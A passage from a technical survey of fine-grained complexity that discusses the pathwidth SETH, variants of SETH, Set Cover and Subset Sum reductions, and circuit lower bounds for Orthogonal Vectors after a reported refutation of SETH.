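A 1.99^pw algorithm for Independent Set would therefore solve k-SAT in about 1.99^n time for every k. A longer gadget of constant pathwidth can replace the clique and allow clauses of any width, so the same algorithm would also refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis. The full bound still holds under that hypothesis. Formulas of fixed width can now be solved directly in 2^(o(n)) time, so the hard graphs have to come from formulas with wide clauses.

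For Dominating Set, the reduction has to use fewer than n paths. Each path has three states, so 64 paths are enough to encode all 2^100 assignments to 100 variables. Using larger groups of variables brings the pathwidth close to n/log₂ 3, and 3^(n/log₂ 3) equals 2^n.

### The pathwidth SETH

These reductions go only from satisfiability to graph problems. *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (Lampis, 2024) introduced a hypothesis for which many of them also work in reverse. The pathwidth of a formula is that of its primal graph, in which two variables are adjacent if they occur in the same clause. The pathwidth SETH is the hypothesis that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time (2-ε)^pw times a polynomial in n, even if the input includes a path decomposition of width pw.

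A 2^(o(n)) algorithm for 3-SAT does not refute this, because n can be much larger than pw. For a formula with 10,000 variables and pathwidth 100, the table method needs about 2^101 entries per bag, while a 2^(n/√log n)-time algorithm would take about 2^2743 steps. The October algorithms could be faster than the table method only if n were below roughly pw·√log n.

An older theorem by Iwata and Yoshida describes the same difference in terms of machines. Refuting the pathwidth SETH is equivalent to simulating every nondeterministic machine with k + O(log n) bits of memory in time (2-ε)^k times a polynomial in n. The October algorithms led to a faster simulation of nondeterministic machines, but its running time depends on the number of steps the machine takes, which can be far larger than its number of bits of memory.

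Unlike SETH, the pathwidth SETH does not depend on clause width. Splitting a wide clause into clauses of width 3 can add many variables, but they form a chain, so a path decomposition can introduce them a few at a time, and the pathwidth increases by at most 2. Lampis shows that the pathwidth SETH is equivalent to the corresponding hypotheses for CNF formulas with clauses of any width and for Max-SAT, where counting the satisfied clauses adds only O(log n) to the pathwidth.

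This also explains why the CNF-SAT hypothesis implies the pathwidth SETH. Given any CNF formula on n variables, we can split its clauses and put all n original variables into every bag, which gives pathwidth at most n + 1. A (2-ε)^pw algorithm then solves the formula in time (2-ε)^n, up to a polynomial factor in its length. The converse isn't known, so the pathwidth SETH might be true even if the CNF-SAT hypothesis is false.

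Lampis proved that refuting the pathwidth SETH is equivalent to achieving any one of the following running times, for some ε > 0:

| Problem | Running time, up to polynomial factors |
|---|---|
| q-Colouring, for some fixed q ≥ 3 | (q-ε)^pw |
| Independent Set | (2-ε)^pw |
| Dominating Set | (3-ε)^pw |
| Set Cover, where pw is the pathwidth of the graph that joins each set to its elements | (2-ε)^pw |
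| Colouring with any number of colours | pw^((1-ε)pw) |
| Hitting all cycles of length 4 with as few vertices as possible | (√2-ε)^(pw²) |

So a 1.99^pw algorithm for Independent Set would also give an algorithm for Dominating Set with a base below 3. In August 2026, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lu, 2026) added a problem from game theory to the list: finding a pure Nash equilibrium in a game where each player has at most α strategies and a payoff that depends on at most Δ other players. Lu solves this in time α^(⌊Δ/2+1⌋·pw), up to a polynomial factor, and shows that improving this running time is equivalent to refuting the pathwidth SETH.

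Because of these equivalences, every failed attempt to beat one of the bounds is evidence for all of them. A single success would remove them all, as happened this autumn to the bounds for the problems equivalent to shortest paths.

Colouring also illustrates how much more this hypothesis gives than the proposed replacements for ETH. According to Brunner and colleagues, Lampis pointed out on 27 October that Weak ETH, which is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), preserves many ETH bounds but not the logarithmic factors in their exponents. For colouring a graph of treewidth t with as few colours as possible, the consequences are:

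| Assumption | Ruled out, up to polynomial factors |
|---|---|
| SH | 2^(O(t^(1-ε))) for every ε > 0 |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | 2^(o(t log t)), if one can compute where each saving begins |
| Pathwidth SETH | t^((1-ε)t) for every ε > 0 |

The middle row is from Molter. Only the pathwidth SETH determines the constant in front of t log t, which ETH had left open.

### Weaker forms of SETH

In a second paper, Lampis (2024), in *Circuits and Backdoors*, sorted many variants of SETH into five classes. The hypotheses within a class are equivalent, and each class follows from the one above it in this table:

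| Exhaustive search is essentially optimal for | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|
| k-SAT as k grows (SETH) | False |
| Max-k-SAT as k grows | Open, but doubtful |
| Circuits with n inputs and depth at most εn | Open |
| Formulas with a 2-SAT backdoor | Open |
| Circuits of any depth | Open |

A 2-SAT backdoor is a set of b variables such that every assignment to them leaves only clauses of width at most 2. The remaining formula is solvable in polynomial time, so trying all assignments to the backdoor takes 2^b times a polynomial. The hypothesis states that no algorithm improves on the base 2.

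The refutation disproves every hypothesis in the SETH class, and this gives some new algorithms. One of these hypotheses concerns colouring graphs with a small hub, which is a set of h vertices whose removal leaves only pieces of bounded size, each attached to a bounded number of hub vertices. Esmer, Focke, Marx and Rzążewski showed under SETH that colouring such a graph with q colours takes essentially q^h time. Lampis proved that this bound is equivalent to SETH, so it is false too.

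The October algorithms colour these graphs in 2^(o(h)) time, up to a polynomial factor. The reduction to SAT encodes the colour of each hub vertex in about log₂ q bits. For each piece, it determines which colourings of the piece's neighbours in the hub extend to the piece, and adds clauses that exclude the others. If a piece has at most five such neighbours and q is 4, these clauses have width at most 10. The number of variables does not grow with the number of pieces.

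The corresponding bound for Max-Cut on graphs with a small hub belongs to the Max-SAT class. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The class also contains the Max-SAT version of SETH that would still support the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. That version remains open because no one has published a single saving that holds for all clause widths.

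The October algorithms don't extend to the three classes below Max-SAT because the circuits and formulas in those classes can be far larger than the number of inputs or backdoor variables. The hypothesis for circuits of depth εn supports the bounds for treewidth. It is a slightly weaker form of the assumption about depth o(n) that supports the quadratic bound for edit distance. The branching program that Barrington's theorem gives for a circuit of depth εn has only five nodes per layer, so a formula of constant pathwidth can describe its computation. Adding the n inputs to every bag gives pathwidth n + O(1). The formula is exponentially long, but for small ε its length adds less to the running time than a (2-δ)^pw algorithm would save.

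All the classes except the one for circuits of any depth imply the pathwidth SETH. Whether that class also implies it is an open problem.

### Hitting Set and Set Splitting

The difference between fixed and unlimited width reappears in problems about sets. In the 2016 journal version of *On Problems as Hard as CNF-SAT*, Cygan and colleagues proved that SETH is equivalent to the same statement about Hitting Set or Set Splitting, with set size in place of clause width. Set Splitting is the problem of dividing n elements into two groups so that no given set lies entirely in one group.

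Like Hitting Set, Set Splitting can now be solved in 2^(o(n)) time when the sets have bounded size, and here the translation into a formula needs no extra variables. For example, the set {1, 2, 5} becomes the two clauses (x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x5) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x5).

For sets of any size, the equivalence is with the CNF-SAT hypothesis instead. The reductions for Hitting Set need some care in both directions, because increasing the number of variables or elements by even a constant factor would weaken the exponent in the resulting bound.

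A reduction from Hitting Set to CNF-SAT has to express the limit on the number of chosen elements without a counting circuit. One can divide the elements into blocks of 100, guess the number s of elements chosen in each block, and use clauses of width s + 1 to exclude every choice of more than s elements from that block. Guessing multiplies the running time by 101^(n/100), or about 2^(0.067n), and larger blocks make this factor smaller.

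In the other direction, the difficulty is that sets have no negations. With one element for each literal, there would be 2n elements, and a 2^(0.9N) algorithm for N elements would take 2^(1.8n) time. Cygan and colleagues encode groups of variables more compactly. A block of 100 elements has about 10^29 subsets of size 50, which is more than the number of assignments to 96 variables. Larger blocks bring the ratio of elements to variables as close to 1 as desired. The remaining steps are:

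1. Require the solution to hit every set of 51 elements within a block. It must then contain at least 50 elements of each block, and an overall limit of 50 per block makes this exact.
2. Suppose that the subset A of a block represents some assignment to its variables. The 50 elements outside A form a set that every permitted choice hits, except A itself.
3. For each clause, consider every combination of assignments to the blocks involved that makes the clause false. Combine the corresponding sets from step 2 into one. The solution misses this set only if it represents exactly that combination.

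A clause of width k produces at most 2^(96k) sets, which is a constant when k is fixed. For wide clauses, the branching method first shortens them to a width proportional to log m, so the number of sets is polynomial in m. A 2^((1-ε)n) algorithm for Hitting Set would therefore refute the CNF-SAT hypothesis, even if it worked only for sets of logarithmic size.

The same blocks work for Set Splitting. Two extra elements mark the "chosen" and "unchosen" sides, and a set containing only those two forces them onto different sides. Adding the "unchosen" marker to any other set forces at least one of that set's original elements onto the chosen side, as in Hitting Set.

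### The Set Cover Conjecture

In Set Cover, the input is m sets over n elements, and the task is to cover all the elements with as few sets as possible. This is Hitting Set with the roles of sets and elements exchanged, so n counts the elements to cover rather than the objects to choose from. Dynamic programming over all subsets of the elements solves it in time 2^n times a polynomial in m.

Cygan and colleagues expected SETH to imply that this is optimal but couldn't prove it. The claim of optimality is now called the Set Cover Conjecture: for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves Set Cover with sets of size at most k in time 2^((1-ε)n) times a polynomial in m. Lampis described finding an implication in either direction between this conjecture and SETH as a major open problem, so the refutation of SETH does not decide the conjecture.

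The October algorithms solve Set Cover in time 2^(o(n)) if the sets have bounded size and the number of sets, m, is proportional to the number of elements, n. A formula can then use one variable per set, and the circuit that checks the cover has O(n) gates. But there may be up to about n^k sets of size k, and writing down which n/k of them to choose takes around n log n bits. That is too many for the October algorithms, as it was for Travelling Salesman. Any hard instances must have many more sets than elements.

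The refutation of SETH removes some of the support for the Set Cover Conjecture. Cygan and colleagues had justified the conjecture with a theorem that, under SETH, even deciding whether the number of set covers is odd takes nearly 2^n time. The conjecture also uncomfortably resembles SETH. Koivisto found in 2009 that Set Cover has a faster algorithm when every set has at most k elements, for any fixed k, but the saving shrinks as k grows. Under the conjecture, this shrinkage is unavoidable, as it was for k-SAT under SETH.

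A more specific reason for doubt is that the Set Cover Conjecture and Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture cannot both be true, as Björklund and Kaski proved in 2024. Strassen's conjecture concerns tensors, three-dimensional arrays of numbers that describe sums of products of three factors. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of products needed to write its sum when each factor may be a linear combination of variables. Roughly, the conjecture is that large powers of a fixed d × d × d tensor have nearly the smallest rank possible, about d^r for the r-th power. It would imply that multiplying two n × n matrices takes only n^(2+o(1)) steps.

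A shorter proof by Kevin Pratt shows how Set Cover is involved. Because the sets are small, the sets of any cover can be divided into three groups, each used to cover about a third of the elements. An algorithm can compute how many sets are needed to cover each subset of n/3 elements. There are about 1.89^n such subsets, far fewer than 2^n. It then has to find three disjoint subsets that together contain every element and need few enough sets in total. Counting these combinations means evaluating a sum of products of three factors, which takes little more than 1.89^n steps if the asymptotic rank conjecture holds.

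So a proof of Strassen's conjecture would refute the Set Cover Conjecture. No one has found such a proof yet, and it would also lower the exponent of matrix multiplication from OpenAI's 9/4 to 2. But the sum in Pratt's argument resembles sums for which algebraic identities gave unexpected savings this autumn, so it would be unwise to rely on the Set Cover Conjecture as heavily as on the CNF-SAT hypothesis.

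### Subset Sum and the size of the target

The October algorithms give nothing new for Subset Sum, as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity. Bellman's method from the 1950s is fast when the target t is small. It adds one number at a time, recording which totals up to t are reachable, and takes O(nt) steps. Bringmann later reduced this to about n + t. It remains open whether an algorithm can take time t^(1-ε) for some ε > 0.

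Two lower bounds suggested that Subset Sum, with n numbers and target t, can't be solved in time much less than t. Cygan and colleagues showed that, under the Set Cover Conjecture, no algorithm runs in time t^(1-ε) times a polynomial in n, for any ε > 0. Abboud, Bringmann, Hermelin and Shabtay showed in 2019 that, under SETH, no algorithm runs in time t^(1-ε)·2^(o(n)).

A short version of the reduction from Set Cover represents each set by a number in binary. Element i contributes 2^(i-1), so {1, 2} becomes 3 and {1, 4} becomes 9. With four elements, the target is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. But carries can make the numbers add up to the target even when the sets don't cover every element. The sets {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {1} and {2} give 3 + 9 + 1 + 2 = 15, although none of them contains element 3.

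Additional digits that add up the sizes of the sets rule out the false solution, which has total size 6 instead of 4. The only way to write 15 as a sum of four powers of two is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, so a solution of total size 4 contains every element exactly once. Further digits count the sets. To allow overlapping sets, the reduction first adds all subsets of each given set, which increases the number of sets by at most a constant factor because the sets have bounded size. The target t is about 2^n times a polynomial in n and m, where n is the number of elements. An algorithm that solves Subset Sum in time t^0.9 times a polynomial would therefore solve Set Cover in about 2^(0.9n) time.

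This bound still holds if the Set Cover Conjecture is true. Lampis uses the bound to derive the pathwidth SETH from the conjecture. A formula can describe a solution to Subset Sum by recording the running total after each number. Each total depends only on the one before it, so the pathwidth is only slightly more than log₂ t, although the formula has at least n·log₂ t variables. If the pathwidth SETH were false, one could therefore solve Subset Sum in time t^(1-δ) times a polynomial, for some δ > 0, and the Set Cover Conjecture would be false too.

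The 2019 bound for Subset Sum has lost its basis. It was stronger than the bound from Set Cover because the number of numbers in its instances is only proportional to log t, whereas the reduction from Set Cover creates a number for every set. For example, an algorithm that runs in time t^0.9 · 2^(√n) on n numbers would have refuted SETH. It would not contradict the Set Cover Conjecture, because a set system over u elements can produce so many numbers that 2^(√n) exceeds 2^u. The CNF-SAT hypothesis can't simply replace SETH, because the reduction from k-SAT starts with sparsification. The 2019 paper's bound for finding a path that is both short and cheap also relied on SETH, through a theorem about solving many small Subset Sum instances at once, and it now needs a new argument.

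## What can be proved without any hypothesis?

Unlike a bound with a complete proof, the conjectures about Set Cover, pathwidth and Orthogonal Vectors (OV) could all fail as suddenly as SETH did. For OV and k-Dominating Set, researchers have proved that exhaustive search is nearly optimal, but only for restricted kinds of computation. The October algorithms also yield a lower bound, because a fast satisfiability algorithm implies that certain other problems need large circuits.

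A lower bound for unrestricted Boolean circuits would be ideal because it would limit every algorithm. Any algorithm that takes T steps gives a circuit with O(T log T) gates. But the strongest bound so far for any function in P on n input bits is about 3.5n gates, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026). An OV instance with two lists of N vectors of dimension d has 2Nd input bits. When d is about log N, a bound of N^1.9 gates would be almost the square of the input length, and nobody can yet prove even a superlinear bound.

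### Exhaustive search as a circuit

A constant-depth circuit consists of AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and negates only input bits. The number of gates on a path from an input to the output has a fixed limit, however long the input is. Exhaustive search for OV needs only three layers:

OR over all pairs (a, b) of [AND over all coordinates i of (¬a_i ∨ ¬b_i)].

For each pair of vectors a and b, one from each list, and each position i, a bottom gate outputs 1 unless a and b both have a 1 in position i. A middle gate for each pair outputs 1 if all of that pair's bottom gates do, and the top gate outputs 1 if any middle gate does. With 1,000 vectors in each list and 30 positions, the circuit has 30 million bottom gates, a million middle gates and one top gate.

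A formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate, so it has to recompute any intermediate result it uses twice. Its size is the number of leaves, the places where it reads an input bit.

A branching program is a kind of flowchart. Each node reads one input bit, and its value determines which of two nodes comes next, until the program reaches an answer. Running the program requires storing only the current node, so a program with S nodes needs about log₂ S bits of memory. The branching programs used for edit distance were nondeterministic.

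### Formulas and branching programs

Kane and Williams (2017), in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture for Branching Programs and Formulas*, proved that both models need about N² size for OV, up to logarithmic factors, once d is somewhat larger than log₂ N. For formulas the argument goes as follows:

1. A formula with L leaves reads N different vectors from the first list, so it reads some vector v at no more than L/N leaves.
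2. Fix all the other vectors. The remaining formula has at most L/N leaves and depends only on v.
3. Choose the fixed vectors so that the remaining question is hard. With d = 4, for example, the vector 1100 is orthogonal to 0011 and to no other vector with two 1s. In general, the second list can encode any set S of up to N vectors with d/2 ones each, so that v is orthogonal to something in the list exactly when v belongs to S. The other vectors in the first list consist entirely of 1s, so they play no part.
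4. From N candidate vectors one can form 2^N different sets S, and there are far fewer small formulas than that. For some S, the remaining formula must therefore have about N/log d leaves, which makes L at least about N²/log d.

*New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (Choudhury, Limaye and colleagues, 2026) lets S be any set of N vectors, rather than drawing it from N candidates chosen in advance. The number of possible sets is then exponential in Nd instead of N. This raises the lower bound for formulas to the order of N²d leaves, which exhaustive search matches up to a constant factor. For branching programs, the paper proves a lower bound of N²d/log(Nd).

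Kane and Williams point out that these bounds are about as strong as anyone can prove for any explicit function. The method, which goes back to Nechiporuk in 1966, never gives a bound larger than roughly the square of the input length. A nearly cubic bound for OV with three lists would be a breakthrough.

The hard instances must have a special structure. Kane and Williams also studied random vectors in which each bit is 1 with probability 1/2. Among a million such vectors, an orthogonal pair almost certainly exists if the dimension is much lower than about 96, and almost certainly doesn't if it is much higher. Around this dimension, constant-depth formulas of truly subquadratic size give the right answer on nearly all instances. The formulas can leave out most of the vectors, because only about a third of the bits are 1 in the vectors of an orthogonal pair, compared with half in a typical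 vector.

### Circuits without negation

A monotone circuit has only AND and OR gates and no negations. Such a circuit can decide whether *no* pair is orthogonal, because changing a 0 to a 1 can destroy an orthogonal pair but never create one. Choudhury and colleagues proved that for every ε > 0 there is a c such that monotone circuits need on the order of N^(2-ε) gates to do this in dimension c log N. This is the low-dimension form of the OV conjecture, restricted to monotone circuits.

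For k-OV, which has k lists, both monotone circuits and circuits of any fixed depth provably need size N^(k-ε) when the dimension is N^ε. The proof adapts the 2018 reduction from cliques in hypergraphs to OV. For a clique of size q in a hypergraph with M vertices, each list contains a vector for every set of q/k vertices. N is therefore about M^(q/k), so a lower bound of nearly M^q for cliques becomes one of nearly N^k for k-OV.

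In an h-uniform hypergraph, where each hyperedge joins h vertices, the vectors have dimension about M^h. The older bounds for constant-depth circuits assumed that q is constant, which makes this dimension a power of N. *Fine-Grained AC⁰ Lower Bounds for k-OV, k-XOR, and k-SUM* (Lin, 2026) proves a bound for circuits of any fixed depth on much shorter vectors, with dimension proportional to k log N. However, it shows only that the exponent grows in proportion to k, not that it is close to k.

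### Planting a hyperclique

In November 2026 Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* raised the exponent to nearly k. At every fixed depth, k-OV in dimension (log N)^K needs at least N^(k-ε) gates, where K is a constant that depends on k, ε and the depth. The main step is a bound for cliques whose size q grows with the hypergraph. If q is M^0.1, for example, log N is at least about M^0.1/k, so the dimension M^h is at most about (k log N)^(10h).

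Exhaustive search has a gate for every possible position of the clique. Chukhin's proof shows that a circuit with far fewer gates must fail for some positions:

1. **Plant a clique.** Take a random hypergraph in which hyperedges are just too rare for a clique of q vertices to appear by chance. Choose q vertices at random. Treat the missing hyperedges among them as variables, and fix everything else. Almost always, the only way to create a clique is to add all the missing hyperedges. If three are missing, the circuit has to compute the product x1·x2·x3.
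2. **Trace the product.** Write each AND as xy and each OR as x + y − xy, so that every gate computes a polynomial. A single variable involves only h of the planted vertices, while the product at the output involves all q. Now walk down from the output, always moving to an input whose polynomial has a term involving more than s planted vertices, where s is a suitable fraction of q. The walk ends at a gate that multiplies two terms with at most s vertices each to get one with more than s.
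3. **Bound the chance for one gate.** Polynomials computed by small constant-depth circuits are dominated by terms with few variables, as a theorem by Avishay Tal shows. Such a term involves few vertices of the hypergraph, so it is very unlikely to cover more than s planted vertices at random positions. For any particular gate, the probability is roughly M^(-s), apart from a correction for the number of hyperedges.
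4. **Count the gates.** Almost every planting needs some gate of this kind, so there must be about M^s gates, again apart from the correction.

With the best choice of s, the exponent is about 0.25q for ordinary graphs, 0.70q for h = 10 and 0.95q for h = 100. It gets closer to q as h grows because a given fraction of the vertices then contains a much smaller fraction of the hyperedges, which makes the correction smaller. The proof for OV therefore uses hypergraphs instead of graphs.

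The reduction from k-OV extends the bound to k-Dominating Set. It either fixes each possible edge of the graph in advance or includes it exactly when a certain input bit is 0, so it needs no additional gates. Therefore, for every k ≥ 2 and δ > 0, a circuit of any fixed depth needs at least n^(k-δ) gates to decide whether a graph with n vertices has a dominating set of size k, when n is large enough.

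For OV in depth three, Chukhin gives a shorter proof that covers dimensions barely above log₂ N. Chukhin fixes a random half of the vectors. This almost certainly determines the output of any bottom gate that reads many vectors, so the surviving gates read only O(log N) free bits on average. Copying these gates wherever the circuit uses them turns a circuit with W wires into a formula with about W·log N leaves. Nechiporuk's method shows that the formula needs about N² log N leaves, so W must be at least on the order of N². Kane and Williams had conjectured a slightly weaker bound.

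### Why general algorithms can be faster

Some of these bounds hold even where OV has a truly subquadratic algorithm. The table method records which of the 2^d possible vectors occur. In dimension d = 1.5·log₂ N, it takes N^1.5 steps up to logarithmic factors, but formulas and depth-three circuits need size at least on the order of N². For a million vectors of dimension 30, the table method takes about 30 billion steps instead of a trillion. It reuses each table entry many times, which a formula cannot do, and fills in the table over d rounds, which would need too many layers for a constant-depth circuit.

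Constant-depth circuits also fail at much simpler tasks. Deciding whether an odd number of n bits are 1 takes a single pass over the input, but a depth-three circuit for it needs 2^(c√n) gates for some constant c > 0. Similarly, Razborov proved in 1985 that monotone circuits need more than polynomial size to decide whether a graph has a perfect matching, although an ordinary algorithm does so in polynomial time.

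Fischer's hyperclique algorithm does not contradict the lower bounds for hypercliques, because its number of rounds grows with log n, so a circuit that follows it does not have constant depth. The bounds also allow larger savings than Fischer's.

Lower bounds for restricted models can still guide the search for algorithms. A truly subquadratic algorithm for OV in moderate dimension, if there is one, can't be a small constant-depth circuit, and it has to store and reuse intermediate results.

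### A lower bound from the October algorithms

The October algorithms prove a circuit lower bound by the same method, due largely to Ryan Williams, that connects faster edit distance algorithms to bounds for E^NP (exponential time with immediate access to answers to NP problems). Jahanjou, Miles and Viola (2013), in *Local reductions*, tightened the method and listed three consequences for satisfiability:

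| If this is possible | Then some problem in E^NP has no |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT in time 2^(εn) for every ε > 0 (ETH fails) | circuits of linear size |
| k-SAT in time 2^(εn) for every k, with one ε < 1 (SETH fails) | series-parallel circuits of linear size |
| Satisfiability with clauses of width n^α, for some α > 0, in time 2^(n − ω(n/log log n)) | circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth |

The October algorithms are deterministic and subexponential, so they meet the first condition. They don't reach the clause widths in the third row, but this makes no difference, because the first row's conclusion includes those of the other two rows.

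The actual running time gives slightly more than a linear bound. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, set out the argument in detail:

1. Start with a problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in 2^n steps but not in 2^(n/2). Such problems exist by a classical theorem.
2. Translate the machine's computation into a 3-CNF formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. The formula has about 2^n clauses, up to a polynomial factor, but it is so regular that a circuit with O(n) gates can produce any clause from its number.
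3. Consider the problem of finding the value of a given variable in the formula's first satisfying assignment. This problem is in E^NP. Suppose it had a circuit C with only s gates.
4. A nondeterministic machine could then guess C, which describes a value for every variable. To check the guess, it builds a new circuit that takes a clause number, looks up the clause, uses three copies of C to find the values of its variables and outputs 1 if the clause is false. The guess is correct exactly when this new circuit never outputs 1.
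5. The new circuit has O(s + n) gates, so the Tseitin encoding gives a 3-CNF formula of proportional size. The October algorithms test it in time 2^(O(s/√log s)).

If s were below a small enough constant times n√log n, the whole procedure would take fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, which is impossible by the choice of the problem. Therefore, some problem in E^NP needs on the order of n√log n gates for infinitely many input lengths n.

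Wu and Wang note that OpenAI's paper states this bound as a corollary, and Chukhin and colleagues describe it as the first superlinear circuit lower bound for E^NP. The improvement is small, since √log₂ n is only 10 even for n = 2^100. A bound of n log n is still open, but it would follow by the same argument from a satisfiability algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n/log n)) on formulas with linearly many clauses.

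The bound applies to circuits whose gates have two inputs. Wu and Wang prove one that is weaker by a factor of log log n for circuits with two-input XOR gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. A gate with many inputs leads to a long clause, and splitting the clause would add too many variables. Instead, they add a single variable z to the clause, allow z = 1 only if every literal in the clause is false, and count assignments with z = 1 as −1. A true clause then gives a total of 1, because z must be 0, and a false clause gives 1 − 1 = 0, because z can take either value. The October algorithms can count solutions, so the signed total can be computed by counting the solutions in which an even number of these new variables equal 1 and subtracting those in which an odd number do.

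### If the OV conjecture is true

Refuting the OV conjecture was also known to imply lower bounds for E^NP against circuits with linearly many wires and restricted shape or depth. The October result already gives these bounds, even for circuits with threshold gates, so the difficulty of proving them is no longer an argument for the conjecture.

Williams (2024), in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*, showed that the conjecture also implies lower bounds for circuits of exact threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs equals a given number. If the low-dimension form of the conjecture is true, then for some ε > 0 and infinitely many n, two-layer circuits of these gates need size 2^(εn) to decide whether two n-bit vectors have a 1 in the same position. The strongest unconditional bound Williams mentions for such circuits computing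 a function in P is only about n^1.5.

The proof turns small circuits into a fast OV algorithm. Given two vectors x and y, an exact threshold gate outputs 1 when a number computed from x equals a number computed from y. An algorithm can use sorting to find all pairs for which this happens, without comparing every pair. Williams calls the table of a gate's outputs an equality matrix, and the aim is to write the table for orthogonality as a weighted sum of a few equality matrices.

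For vectors with one bit, two equality matrices are enough. The first has a 1 everywhere, and the second, which is subtracted from it, has a 1 only where both bits are 1. For d bits this gives 2^d matrices, which is no better than the table method. Williams used satisfiability solvers to find a sum of six matrices, instead of 64, that is nonzero exactly at the orthogonal pairs of six-bit vectors. Splitting longer vectors into six-bit blocks gives an OV algorithm that takes about N · 6^(d/6) time, or N · 1.35^d.

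If the number of matrices needed for d bits were 2^(o(d)), longer blocks would reduce the total time to N^(1+ε) in dimension c log N, for every c and every ε > 0. It would not matter how hard the sums are to find, because a fixed block length is enough for each ε and the program can contain the sum for that length. Such an algorithm would refute the low-dimension form, but Williams notes that the moderate-dimension form could still hold.

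Williams had combined the two directions to prove, without any hypothesis, that either E^NP has no series-parallel circuits of linear size or the exponential bound for threshold circuits holds. The first alternative is now known to be true, so the theorem no longer implies anything about the second.

Alman and Li (2025), in *Kronecker Powers, Orthogonal Vectors, and the Asymptotic Spectrum*, derive another bound from the OV conjecture, this one for the N × N Walsh–Hadamard matrix. Each entry of this matrix is 1 or −1 depending on whether the binary numbers of its row and column share an even or odd number of 1s. If the conjecture holds, no circuit with two layers of linear combinations and only N^(1+o(1)) wires can multiply the matrix by a vector. The best proved lower bound is on the order of N log N wires. They also show that proving the stronger bound would rule out subexponential size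 for certain two-layer threshold circuits, for which even superpolynomial lower bounds have been an open problem for decades. Proving the OV conjecture would therefore be at least as hard as solving that problem.
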